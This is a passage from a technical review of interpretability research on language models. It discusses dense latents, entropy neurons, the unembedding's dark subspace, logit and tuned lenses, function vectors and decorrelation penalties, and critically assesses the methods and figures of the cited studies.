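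When steering changed the judgement, the change was usually towards the intended latent. For one pair in layer 13, this happened 81.5% of the time. The researchers then repeated the judging with example passages from other texts. For the eleven pairs they report, in layers 12 to 17, 2.4–5.1% of judgements were unclear with examples from the same text, and 53–80% were unclear with examples from other texts.

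Their explanation is that each pair acts as a register that tracks which of the text's main ideas is currently active. The pair would then resemble a pronoun like "she", which refers to someone different in each story. If this is right, no fixed list of tokens could name such a latent, and tokens could at best name what it stands for in one text.

However, the latents may have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise. A continuation about a casino will seldom look like a passage about children's mental health, even if the two share some general property. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions in BERT looked meaningful within one dataset, which suggests another concern. A single text has only a few topics, so many directions might separate them and steer the model from one to another. Repeating the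 steering test with random directions from the same layers would show how much of the effect is specific to these latents.

### Long vectors that hardly move the logits

The largest class of dense latents at layer 25 lies in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. To find such directions, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes the unembedding matrix as

$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

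The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in logit space. A step of length 1 along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i u_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the distance the logits move. If $\sigma_i$ is nearly zero, an activation can have a large component along $v_i$ with little direct effect on the logits.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix fall almost to zero at around the 755th of 768. About a dozen directions therefore form a near-nullspace. They also found neurons in the last layer whose large output vectors lie almost entirely in this near-nullspace. This is surprising because weight decay should shrink such large vectors unless they are useful.

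They are useful because of layer normalisation, the rescaling step that comes just before the unembedding. Suppose the final activation is the sum of a part $a$ that affects the logits and a perpendicular part $n$ in the near-nullspace. Normalisation divides both by their combined length, so in $d$ dimensions, leaving aside the step that subtracts the mean,

$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\; W_U\, a}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + \|n\|^2}}$$

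A longer $n$ scales down every logit by the same factor. If the logits of two plausible tokens differ by 4 when $n$ is zero, their probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8%. If $n$ grows to the same length as $a$, the difference shrinks to 2.83 and the probabilities become 94.4% and 5.6%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rises from 0.13 to 0.31 bits.

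To check that this is how the neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They repeated the measurement with the normalisation factor fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the factor made no significant difference. For six of the "entropy neurons", it removed much of the change in loss.

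Entropy neurons seem to keep the model's predictions from becoming overconfident. When GPT-2 Small reads the same 100 tokens twice, its predictions become very confident during the repetition. Holding one entropy neuron at its average from before the repetition reduced the entropy of those predictions further, by up to 70%. Such a neuron slightly raises the loss when a prediction is right, but prevents a large loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

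In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale in place of layer normalisation. The entropy neurons became inactive, which is further evidence that their effect depends on normalisation. The models' loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 on one set of test texts, so regulating confidence in this way is probably helpful but not essential.

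In Gemma, Sun and colleagues looked for latents with more than 20% of their reading direction's length in the ten weakest directions of the unembedding. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have about 7% there. Only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 passed this test, but three quarters of those were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The activity of one antipodal pair closely followed the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers fixed the normalisation factor. Other latents that passed the test had no noticeable effect on entropy, so their function is still unclear.

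How uncertain the model should be is not a fact about any one word, but such content doesn't have to lie in the near-nullspace. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which directly raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Because these neurons affect the whole vocabulary, a few tokens would describe their effect poorly.

### What else the weak directions carry

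Before these studies of entropy, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examined the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in Llama 2 models. Cancedda called this subspace "dark" because researchers who read activations through the vocabulary tend to overlook it. It seemed a good place for a model to store long-range information without affecting the next prediction.

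Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace exists primarily to support attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, so when it has nothing useful to fetch, it often puts most of its attention on the first token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward layer at layer 3 makes that token an attention sink by writing a very long, almost entirely dark vector there. Removing the dark part of the first token's activation sharply increased the loss, but exchanging the dark parts of the other tokens' activations between texts did not.

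More recent work supports the original idea after all. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) used sequences that contained the same 64 random tokens twice. They left the first token unchanged and exchanged the dark parts of later tokens, which reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy at copying the second half by up to 95%. As a control, they exchanged enough directions from the middle of the singular-value spectrum to harm ordinary text prediction equally, and copying remained largely intact.

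They then tested questions where the passage contradicts what the model has learned, so that it has to choose between the passage and its memory. Here they shuffled the dark parts among the positions within each text, in layers 20 to 23. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B and give the share of cases in which the model preferred the answer from the passage or, for the last three tests, the true answer from memory:

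| Test | No change | Dark parts shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage: NQ-Swap | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| Passage: ConflictQA | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Memory: cities | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Memory: sports | 95% | 93% | 81% |
| Memory: celebrities | 96% | 95% | 80% |

Shuffling the dark parts made the model much worse at using the passage but barely affected its factual recall. Remembered and irrelevant answers became more likely by almost the same amount, so the shuffling didn't specifically favor remembered answers. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the preference for the passage on NQ-Swap fell from 83% to 65%.

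This is compatible with Cancedda's measurements, which averaged the loss over ordinary text. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that their changes raised this average only slightly in most layers. A model can evidently predict most ordinary text quite well while losing much of its ability to copy or follow a passage that contradicts its memory.

The dark subspace also carries some lexical content. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the last activation before the unembedding in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the activation's component in the weakest 5% of the unembedding's singular directions with its average over other texts, and compared this with random changes of the same length. The replacement changed the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed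 the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

This is possible because distance counts every logit equally, while a prediction usually depends on only a few tokens. Changing all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits by 0.01, some up and some down, moves the logit vector a distance of 2.24 and has almost no effect on the probabilities. Raising one logit by 1 and lowering another by 1 moves the vector only 1.41, but if those two tokens were tied and were the only plausible ones, their probabilities would change from 50% each to 88% and 12%.

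Xu's example is "She poured the milk into the", where both "cup" and "glass" are likely. The weakest directions contain an unusually large share of the difference between such leading candidates. Between 85% and 99% of the change in the prediction beyond that caused by the random changes involved the two most likely tokens. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the additional loss. The effect remained when Xu held the normalisation factor fixed, so it's separate from the effect of the entropy neurons.

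The dark subspace helps choose between particular words at the last layer. Nobody has tested whether it does so in earlier layers, where Kuleshova and colleagues made their changes. The studies also use different cut-offs, from the ten weakest directions in Gemma to 205 of 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, so one study's near-nullspace may be a small part of another's dark subspace.

### One unit, many copies or many directions?

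A single unit that a researcher can find and edit could still carry content that no word names. Oskin tested this on the feed-forward units that compute $A \cdot B$ in the most legible of the models with bounded units. Removing any one of these units left the loss almost unchanged, but removing all of them in every layer raised it by 0.65 nats, roughly halving the probability of the correct token on average.

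This could be because the layer contains many copies of the same few operations, so that losing one copy doesn't matter, or because each operation is spread over many units that each contribute a little. To find out which, Oskin replaced the combined output of these units in one layer with a simplified version confined to $r$ directions. Many copies of four operations would write within four directions, so $r = 4$ would be enough, while a layer with many different operations would need a larger $r$.

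In layer 0, four directions restored 95% of the effect. Each operation had about 180 copies, and a single unit's activity could reproduce it with a correlation above 0.9. In layers 9 and 10, Oskin needed about 256 directions. Each operation there was spread over 15–40 units, and the best single unit correlated with it at only 0.4–0.7.

Superposition allows more features than directions, so the number of directions isn't a count of features. The model may also need fewer directions than this number suggests. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74–90% of the variance in the units' activity, yet in layer 10 putting back a single direction restored only 3.7% of the effect on the loss. If the reconstruction adds directions in order of variance, as this result suggests, it adds many that have little effect on the loss before it adds those that have more. A method that ranked directions by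 their effect on the loss might need far fewer than 256. Xu found a similar problem in the unembedding, where removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random ones.

Oskin also compared single units with the best linear combination of all these units in layer 10. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, one unit scored 1.00 for detecting newlines, compared with 0.97 for the combination. Another scored 0.97 for digits, compared with 0.94. For capitalised words, the best unit scored 0.75 and the combination 0.82. Simple properties of the current token can therefore largely be read from single units, even in a deep layer.

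The clearest abstract feature responded to the boundaries of clauses and sentences, including words such as "But", "If" and "When" and the punctuation around reported speech. It was spread over 21 units, no single unit reproduced it, and its direction didn't correspond to any token. Oskin relates such features to function vectors, which steer a model towards a task without spelling out any word.

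From this, Oskin concludes that the model keeps token-like features on single units and spreads abstract ones across many. The comparison isn't quite even, because Oskin chose the token categories in advance and searched for units that detect them, but found the boundary feature by examining directions that were already combinations of units. A fairer test would label clause boundaries in the text and search for the single unit that best detects them. The boundary feature is also simpler than "21 units" may suggest, because a fixed combination of units is a single direction. Someone who knew the direction could read the feature with one dot product, much as Sun and colleagues read sentence position from the residual stream.

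### What a decorrelation penalty changes

If many units carry the same concept, an editor has to change all of them. Oskin tried to prevent this by adding a penalty on correlations between the bounded operands $A$ and $B$ within a layer:

$$\lambda_d\, \frac{1}{C(C-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} R_{ij}^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of operands and $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between operands $i$ and $j$ over the tokens in a batch. The penalty discourages shared building blocks, since a "royalty" feature that serves both "king" and "queen" is active together with the units for each. These are the results for five of the six settings that Oskin trained:

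| Strength $\lambda_d$ | Average correlation | Units that read each concept | Inputs needed to describe a unit | Selective operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62% |

Without the penalty, a few concepts each fed many later units, sometimes over a thousand. With the strongest penalty, hardly any concept fed more than one or two, and each unit combined about 15 inputs. Prediction quality didn't suffer, as perplexity on LAMBADA was 133 with the strongest penalty and 143 without it.

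Editing became much easier. In the original model, changing a concept meant editing a group of units that were active together (median size 562). The side effects, measured as the change in predictions where the units were inactive, grew from 0.002 to 0.014 as the edit got stronger. In the model with the strongest penalty, Oskin could edit a single unit, and the side effects stayed near 0.0001 at every edit strength. Part of this improvement follows directly from the penalty, which stops units from being active together and so breaks up any group defined by shared activity. The measure also leaves out damage to a unit's other meanings, as with Oskin's other edits.

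Oskin reports that the penalty also spread each abstract concept more widely instead of gathering it onto a single unit, and suggests that concentrating a concept would require a different kind of penalty.

The penalty also didn't increase the share of selective operands, which fell from 79% to 62%. It compares units with one another and doesn't reward a unit for being crisp or for having one meaning. Two units can be uncorrelated even if each responds to several unrelated features, provided those features occur independently. The penalty also doesn't prevent a unit's variance from falling, because shrinking all of the unit's deviations from its mean by the same factor leaves its correlations unchanged. The operands remained about as crisp as before, but more of them fell below the variance threshold of 0.003 in Oskin's test.

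Some of those units may still be good detectors, since even a perfect detector fails the test if its feature is rare enough. If the penalty splits one broad unit into several more specific ones, they may all fail although the original passed.

Like Oskin's other results, these come from single training runs at 125 million parameters. The selective share is lower at a strength of 0.3 than at 1. Oskin saw the same pattern at three checkpoints, but checkpoints from one run share a random seed, so another run might give a different result. The quality tests used text similar to the training data. Shared building blocks may be most useful for combining familiar concepts in new ways, and Oskin didn't test whether the models without them are worse at this.

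## What does reading an activation through the vocabulary reveal and miss?

Some of the findings above depend on how researchers translate a direction into tokens, including the finding that a clause-boundary feature doesn't correspond to any token. The usual method applies the model's output step to an activation from the middle of the model, which gives a list of tokens. A clear list of related tokens is good evidence about what the activation contains. If the list looks like noise, the content may have nothing to do with particular words, or the method may not work at that layer.

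### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 and called it the logit lens. To try it on "It was the best of times, it was the", we take the residual stream at the final "the" after, say, the sixth layer. We apply the model's final layer normalisation to these 768 numbers, multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to get 50,257 logits, and list the tokens with the highest scores:

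$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The list shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. After the last layer, the list is the model's actual prediction.

The same calculation works for a single neuron's output. If the neuron has output vector $c$ and activation $a$, it directly contributes $a\,W_U c$ to the logits, apart from the normalisation factor. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by about 7.4. When $a$ is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens with the lowest scores in $W_U c$. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations in models with gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two projections together.

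A list of top tokens is a small part of what the logits contain. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. Five of these are cat words, with output directions (1, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.8, 0), (0.7, 0) and (0.6, 0). Of the rest, 498 are formal words with direction (0, 0.1) and 497 are informal words with direction (0, −0.1). Leaving out normalisation, three different activations give these results:

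| Activation | Logits of the cat words | Logit of each formal word | Logit of each informal word | Probability of a formal word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 | 1 | −1 | 72% |
| (5, 0) | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| (5, −10) | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 | −1 | 1 | 10% |

The top five tokens and their scores are the same every time. In the first activation, they leave out the second coordinate, which accounts for 80% of the squared length and has a large effect on the prediction. The full list of logits loses no information, since the logit of "cat" gives the first coordinate and the logit of any formal word, divided by 0.1, gives the second.

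In GPT-2 Small, the full logit vector gives 50,257 equations for the activation's 768 unknowns. These determine almost everything about the activation except its mean and overall length, which normalisation removes, and its component in the near-nullspace, which barely affects the logits. The top ten tokens and their scores give only ten equations, so content can be present in the logits but missing from the list a person reads.

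### The tuned lens

The logit lens works poorly in the middle layers of many models. A common explanation is that these layers store content along different directions from those the unembedding reads. In the example above, a middle layer might store cat-related content as (0, 5), and a later layer might move it to the first coordinate. Applied at the middle layer, the logit lens would list formal words.

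The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can swap, rotate or stretch coordinates, and $b_\ell$ shifts them. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin found that the logit lens was only 5–8% accurate in the middle layers of the most legible model, while a learned linear lens was 30–36% accurate.

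This training also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a layer represents only that a superlative has appeared and a parallel clause has begun. If such passages often continue with "worst", the lens can learn to output "worst" even though no component has yet computed that word. The logit lens can't learn such associations because it has no trained parameters of its own.

### Where the method works

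Vocabulary reading works best on the outputs of feed-forward layers. Geva and colleagues (2021) proposed that a feed-forward layer acts like a memory, in which each neuron's input weights match a pattern in the text and its output vector is what the layer retrieves. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) decoded these output vectors through the vocabulary and found that they often promoted concepts people could recognise. The researchers also used these readings to control GPT-2's predictions and reduced the toxicity of its output by almost 50%, which is better evidence for the readings than a list of plausible tokens. Dar and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other weight matrices, including those of attention.

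The best-of-times prompt gave a similar result in a conventional GELU model that Oskin trained for comparison. A feed-forward write in layer 10 promoted "best", "worst" and "first", and another in layer 11 promoted "hell", "dead" and "crime". Together they favoured "worst", which the model predicted.

Logits are sums of contributions, so researchers can also calculate how much each component adds directly to a prediction. Oskin did this for a GPT-2-sized model with 46,080 components, counting each feed-forward unit and each attention channel as one. In a typical prediction, 53 components supplied 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token's logit. Oskin also searched for sets of components that could produce the prediction with everything else at that position set to zero. The median set contained eight components, while eight random components never produced the prediction in any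 of the 115 cases tested.

Such sums cover only direct effects. When Oskin removed the largest contributors, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the amount they had supplied, because the remaining components responded to the change. The figure of 53 also depends on letting positive and negative contributions cancel. If one adds their absolute sizes instead, reaching 90% takes about 24,000 components.

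Reading the tokens a feature promotes also complements the more common practice of looking at which inputs activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares descriptions produced by the two methods for 100 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma models. Human evaluators judged the two descriptions similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature and together gave a broader picture. For a further 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a more general concept than the activating text. However, the comparison includes only descriptions that had already passed tests of how well they matched the feature's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't measure how often vocabulary reading works.

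### When does the answer become readable?

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured the layer from which the logit lens's top token remains the model's final prediction in a set of 12-layer models. On average this was layer 9.2, and at 39% of positions it was the last layer.

The answer may already be in the activation before it appears in the vocabulary, but along directions that the unembedding doesn't read. A fixed rotation would then reveal it, though the layers would have to produce that rotation by adding vectors. Oskin looked for the rotation that best matched the activations before the answer appeared to those afterwards. That rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the residual stream also became 1.74 times longer, which a rotation can't cause. These results suggest that the late layers write much of the answer as new content.

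A trace of the best-of-times prompt seems to show earlier signs of the answer. These are the top tokens for some of the feed-forward writes in Oskin's most legible model, with layers numbered from 0:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | swoop, apt, imperson, ang, bal | confusion, highlight, main, frustration, worst |
| 5 | exact, ada, lethal, ad, fully | opposite, line break, exact, last, after |
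| 8 | om, ox, ais, urge, ear | best, day, impact, point, most |
| 9 | est, most, worst, best, least | worst, most, first, longest, hardest |
| 10 | most, best, first, only, new | worst, best, year, only, most |
| 11 | darkest, circle, hearts, happiest, worst | darkest, circle, hearts, happiest, worst |

Under the tuned lens, the layer 5 attention write at the first "of" also decoded to "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", words that often follow a superlative. Oskin concludes that the middle layers represent a superlative frame and an antonym operation, and the last layers turn these into a word. The tuned lens shows this about six layers earlier than the logit lens.

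The late part of this account is convincing, since superlatives dominate both columns from layer 9. The early part is weaker, since "worst" comes fifth in layer 3, after four words with no obvious connection to it. Oskin also read the tuned lens at whichever token position gave the most relevant list for each write, but read the logit lens only at the final position. Some of the six-layer difference may come from that choice. The single word "opposite" in one prompt is weak evidence for an antonym operation. If layer 5 does perform one, removing its write should make "worst" less likely here and have little effect on prompts that call for a synonym.

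### Detection and naming

Oskin also applied the two lenses to every feed-forward unit in this model. Although 78% of the feed-forward operands are selective, the logit lens decoded only 38.7% of the units' writes (7,131 of 18,432) to a nameable category of content. Counting writes that either lens decoded raised the share to 65.3% overall, and from 15% to 73% in one middle layer. Neither lens decoded the remaining 34.7%.

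These are shares of all units, so some of the 35% without a decodable write may not be selective either. If every unit with a decodable write is selective, 12.7% of units (78% − 65.3%) are selective but have a write that neither lens can decode. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, the figure is 34.7%. Oskin describes the decodable units as a subset of the selective ones, which favours the lower figure.

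The test is lenient because a write can pass with either of two lenses. If a meaningless vector had a 10% chance with each lens, independently, it would have a 19% chance of passing at least one. Running random vectors through the same test would show how much this matters. The test is also strict, because the count of nameable units appears to use only seven categories. In a similar map of attention heads, Oskin's categories were modality, time, place names, quantity, action verbs, cognition and people. A unit that promoted the names of colours would be easy to read but might not fit any of them.

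Of the 72 attention heads in the deeper half of the model, 18 can be read clearly. This result doesn't measure the same thing as the feed-forward result, because the labels for attention channels come from the tokens that activate them, while the labels for feed-forward units come from the tokens they promote.

Oskin's papers also seem to disagree about which side of a unit is easier to read. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin calls the inputs that activate a unit polysemantic and the tokens it promotes clean. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, from the same month, Oskin calls detection clean and naming hard. The two papers use these words for different things:

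| Question | How Oskin tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit switch clearly on and off? | Spread of its values over many tokens | 78% of feed-forward operands |
| Do the inputs that activate it have something in common? | Reading lists of activating tokens | About half of the selective attention channels |
| Do the tokens it promotes have something in common? | Logit lens, or either lens | 38.7%, or 65.3% |

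"Clean" detection in the later paper refers to the first question, and "polysemantic" in the earlier paper refers to the second. A unit can be both clean and polysemantic, like the unit for fraud and cricket. Oskin had already described the operands of the original feed-forward units as polysemantic.

The claim that promoted tokens are clean rests mainly on one prediction. Oskin examined the units that contributed most to "worst", and units chosen that way are likely to promote related words. One promoted superlatives, with "worst" ninth in the vocabulary, and another promoted negations, with "worst" 39th. Even so, "worst" ranked below 1,000th for two of the six largest contributors. The 38.7% figure covers all the units, so it better indicates how readable a typical write is.

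In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin sets a stricter standard, requiring that the tokens share something and that the name match the model's behaviour. A component's contribution depends about equally on its output vector and on when it is active. The output vector alone only narrows the possibilities to about a seventh of the vocabulary, or roughly 7,000 tokens.

### Directions that steer but don't decode

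A direction that changes a model's output in a particular way can differ from the matching direction in the vocabulary (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024). Suppose that changing a word from masculine to feminine moves its output vector by (1, 0), and changing it from English to French moves it by (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation makes feminine words and French words more likely by the same amount. To change only the gender, we have to add (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the first difference and 0 with the second.

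The cosine between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is only 0.71, so someone comparing directions by angle could miss the connection. Park and colleagues define a different measure of similarity under which the two kinds of direction agree. The logit lens doesn't have this problem at the last layer because it takes dot products with the token directions, so it would correctly show that (1, −1) changes gender but not language.

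Function vectors are a harder case. To make one, researchers run a model on questions from a task, such as naming a country's capital, with and without several worked examples in the prompt. The function vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this on 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals, translation into Spanish and finding a word's first letter. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. Decoding counted as successful if the logit lens's top ten tokens, at its best layer, included the right one in more than 10% of cases.

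Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both the steering and decoding tests, 10 passed only steering, 3 passed only decoding, and 1 passed neither. Steering sometimes scored much higher than the logit lens. On capitals, the base Llama model scored 88% with steering and 5.6% with the lens. On first letters, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 96% with steering and 4.7% with the lens. Nadaf reports that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task and model, but the detailed results include exceptions, such as translation into Spanish, where the base Mistral model scored 92% with steering and 100% with the lens.

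These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. The 88% comes from the best of eight prompt templates, and the average was 66.5%. More importantly, the lens readings come from runs without steering, in which the base Llama model named the right capital only 8% of the time. If the model isn't about to give the answer, we have little reason to expect the answer in its activations.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. For capitals in the base Llama model, the right token was among the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any later layer. But at the last layer, the logit lens shows the model's own prediction for the next token, so a model about to output "Paris" must have it near the top of the list. The most likely explanation is that the steering and lens tests score answers differently. A steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while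 the lens test required one expected token immediately. The result could also depend on which form of the token Nadaf looked for, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens.

Steering did make answers readable in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the lens's accuracy on naming an object's colour rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf takes this as a sign that function vectors work differently across model families, though differences in how the models phrase their answers might also contribute.

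To check whether the lens was reading along the wrong directions, Nadaf trained a version of the tuned lens. It closed only 1 of 14 gaps (this check counts more gaps than the main comparison does). But its correction could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately. It could turn (0, 5) into (0, 10), but it couldn't make the first coordinate depend on the second. It therefore can't correct a rotation, which is the main purpose of a tuned lens. This restriction makes the negative result weaker evidence that the content is absent, because a less flexible decoder is more likely to miss content that is present. Nadaf argues the opposite, that the restriction makes the result stronger.

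Nadaf then trained a small neural network to decode the answers and compared it with a copy trained on shuffled answers. The network closed 5 of the 10 gaps in the main comparison. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, accuracy rose from 8% to 91%, compared with 35% for the shuffled copy, so the activations contained information that couldn't be read directly through the unembedding.

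The other five cases don't show that the information was missing. Three involved naming an object's colour. The dataset has only about eight colours, so a decoder that lists all of them will nearly always have the right one in its top ten. The network also had trouble with answers it hadn't seen in training. The logit lens reached 80% on plurals in the base Gemma model, while the network reached 0%. The network's failure on synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral model may have the same cause. The remaining case, first letters in the base Llama model, is the only fairly clear failure, where the network scored 33% and the shuffled copy 31%.

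The function vectors are the best evidence for non-lexical content in this study. The same vector makes a model answer "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't be a name for either city. Nadaf decoded the vectors directly and found fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. On average, only 0.3–3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers for any input. The first-letter vector was a partial exception, because most of its top tokens were single characters.

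These vectors also worked best when Nadaf added them early, at layer 6.5 on average for capitals in the base Llama model. Where the lens could decode an answer at all, it typically did so 12 layers after the best steering layer. Decoding the vector through the unembedding skips everything the model computes between the steering layer and the output. The result shows that the vector doesn't promote the answers directly, but the model may still represent the task in a way a person could describe in a few words, such as "name the capital".

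### Is undecodable content non-lexical?

Decoding sometimes fails only because the activation is read along the wrong directions. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* tested whether one component's output helps drive a later component. Scoring the output through the unembedding and the later component with its own layer's directions gave a correlation of −0.02, which suggests no connection. Scoring both with the later layer's directions gave +0.28.

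Oskin found those directions without training a lens. For each token $t$, Oskin placed it at the same position in many contexts $c$ and averaged the resulting input $z$ to layer $\ell$'s feed-forward block:

$$\tilde E[\ell, t] = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} z^{(\ell)}(c, t)$$

This gives every layer its own table of token directions. Even with these tables, only a little over a quarter of what drives a typical unit fell on tokens that the embedding matrix groups into a category. Oskin concludes that the rest has no name in the vocabulary. But when Oskin sorted the rest by the component that supplied it, grammatical categories appeared. So some of it corresponds to recognisable groups of words that the embedding matrix doesn't place close together.

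Measuring decodability by entropy can cause similar mistakes. Oskin infers that the clause-boundary feature has no matching token from the entropy of its write over the vocabulary, which is nearly the highest possible. But entropy also depends on the write's length. A write that raises only the logit of "but", by 0.1, points to a single word, yet it leaves a uniform distribution almost uniform. Entropy is informative only if researchers first scale the writes to a comparable length.

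The last layer is a fairer test, because the unembedding acts directly on its output. Only about 10% of the feed-forward units there had decodable writes. Oskin attributes the low share to fine adjustments spread over many tokens. Apart from changing the normalisation factor, these writes can affect the output only by changing logits, so the full vocabulary can express their effect completely, but a few tokens can't summarise it, just as a list of cat words can't show a shift towards formal language. Such writes can still be easy to describe, as the alphabet latents were, though they may not fit a category such as time or place.

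The evidence for attention is less direct. In the conventional model that Oskin examined, the attention heads promoted unrelated tokens and ranked "worst" below 44,000th. A random vector would rank it around 25,000th on average, so the heads didn't promote "worst", but their output could still be related to words.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin reports that attention writes are at 75–96 degrees to the final logits in every layer, and infers that they lie in a subspace the unembedding discards. That doesn't follow, because a write can change the logits and still be at 90 degrees to the final ones. For example, a write that raises "approval" and lowers "rejection" by the same amount is at exactly 90 degrees to any final logits in which those two tokens score equally. The angle shows how closely a write matches the final logits. To test whether the unembedding discards the write, one has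 to compare its length with the size of the logit changes it causes.

Sakarvadia and colleagues (2023) trained a separate lens for each attention head. Applying such lenses to the conventional model, with random vectors as a control, would show how much of the heads' output is unreadable only because the unembedding uses different directions.

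## Can a model be trained to keep its content in the vocabulary?

A designer can build the vocabulary into a model's architecture, so that a component can only write what tokens express, and then test whether training still produces a good model. Unlike applying a lens to a finished model, this changes what the model stores. Oskin tried this constraint on an attention head before turning to bounded values, and the head stopped responding to the text. This is the only experiment that directly supports the claim in *Legible-by-Construction* that forcing value content into the vocabulary is harmful.

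### The head that collapsed

Oskin states that attention values carry dense, non-lexical content, citing the toy models of superposition and Sun and colleagues' study of dense latents. The argument also has an implicit premise, that token directions can't carry such content without losing something the model needs. If both premises are true, a head that has to write in token directions will do worse than one with a free output projection, which can write along any direction that later layers can use.

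In the experiment, Oskin tied a head's write to the token-embedding matrix so that whatever the head added to the residual stream would decode directly into tokens. The design also applied a sigmoid after the output projection $W_O$, whereas the later bounded heads apply it before. During training the value stopped varying with the input, so the head wrote the same vector for every text. Oskin describes this in a few sentences, without a formula for the tie or the number of runs. There is also no results table, so a reader can't tell how much worse the model became.

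Oskin attributes the collapse to a shortcut. Because the write leads straight to the vocabulary, the head can lower the loss by promoting each token according to how common it is, which requires no information about the text.

### Why a constant lowers the loss

Suppose a model ignores the text and gives the same logits $z$ at every position. Let $f_t$ be the share of the text that consists of token $t$, and $p_t$ the probability that the model assigns to it. The average cross-entropy loss is

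$$L(z) = -\sum_t f_t \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - f_t$$

Every slope is zero when $p_t = f_t$, and because the loss is convex in $z$, this is its minimum. The best constant logit vector is therefore $z_t = \log f_t + c$, the logarithm of each token's frequency plus any number $c$ that is the same for every token and so doesn't affect the probabilities.

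For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the text. With all logits at zero, each token gets a probability of one third and the loss is 1.10 nats. The slopes of the loss with respect to the logits are −0.27, 0.03 and 0.23, so the first training step raises the most common token's logit and lowers the other two. The lowest loss possible without using the context is 0.90 nats.

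An attention head can easily supply such a constant. Its attention weights add up to 1, so if the value vector is the same at every position, the weighted average is that vector wherever the head attends, and the head acts as a bias. Oskin's later models have no bias terms. If the model with the tied head was also built without them, a constant attention head would have supplied the missing bias. One fixed vector can make much of the needed adjustment to the logits, since the token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found shift each logit roughly in proportion to its token's log frequency.

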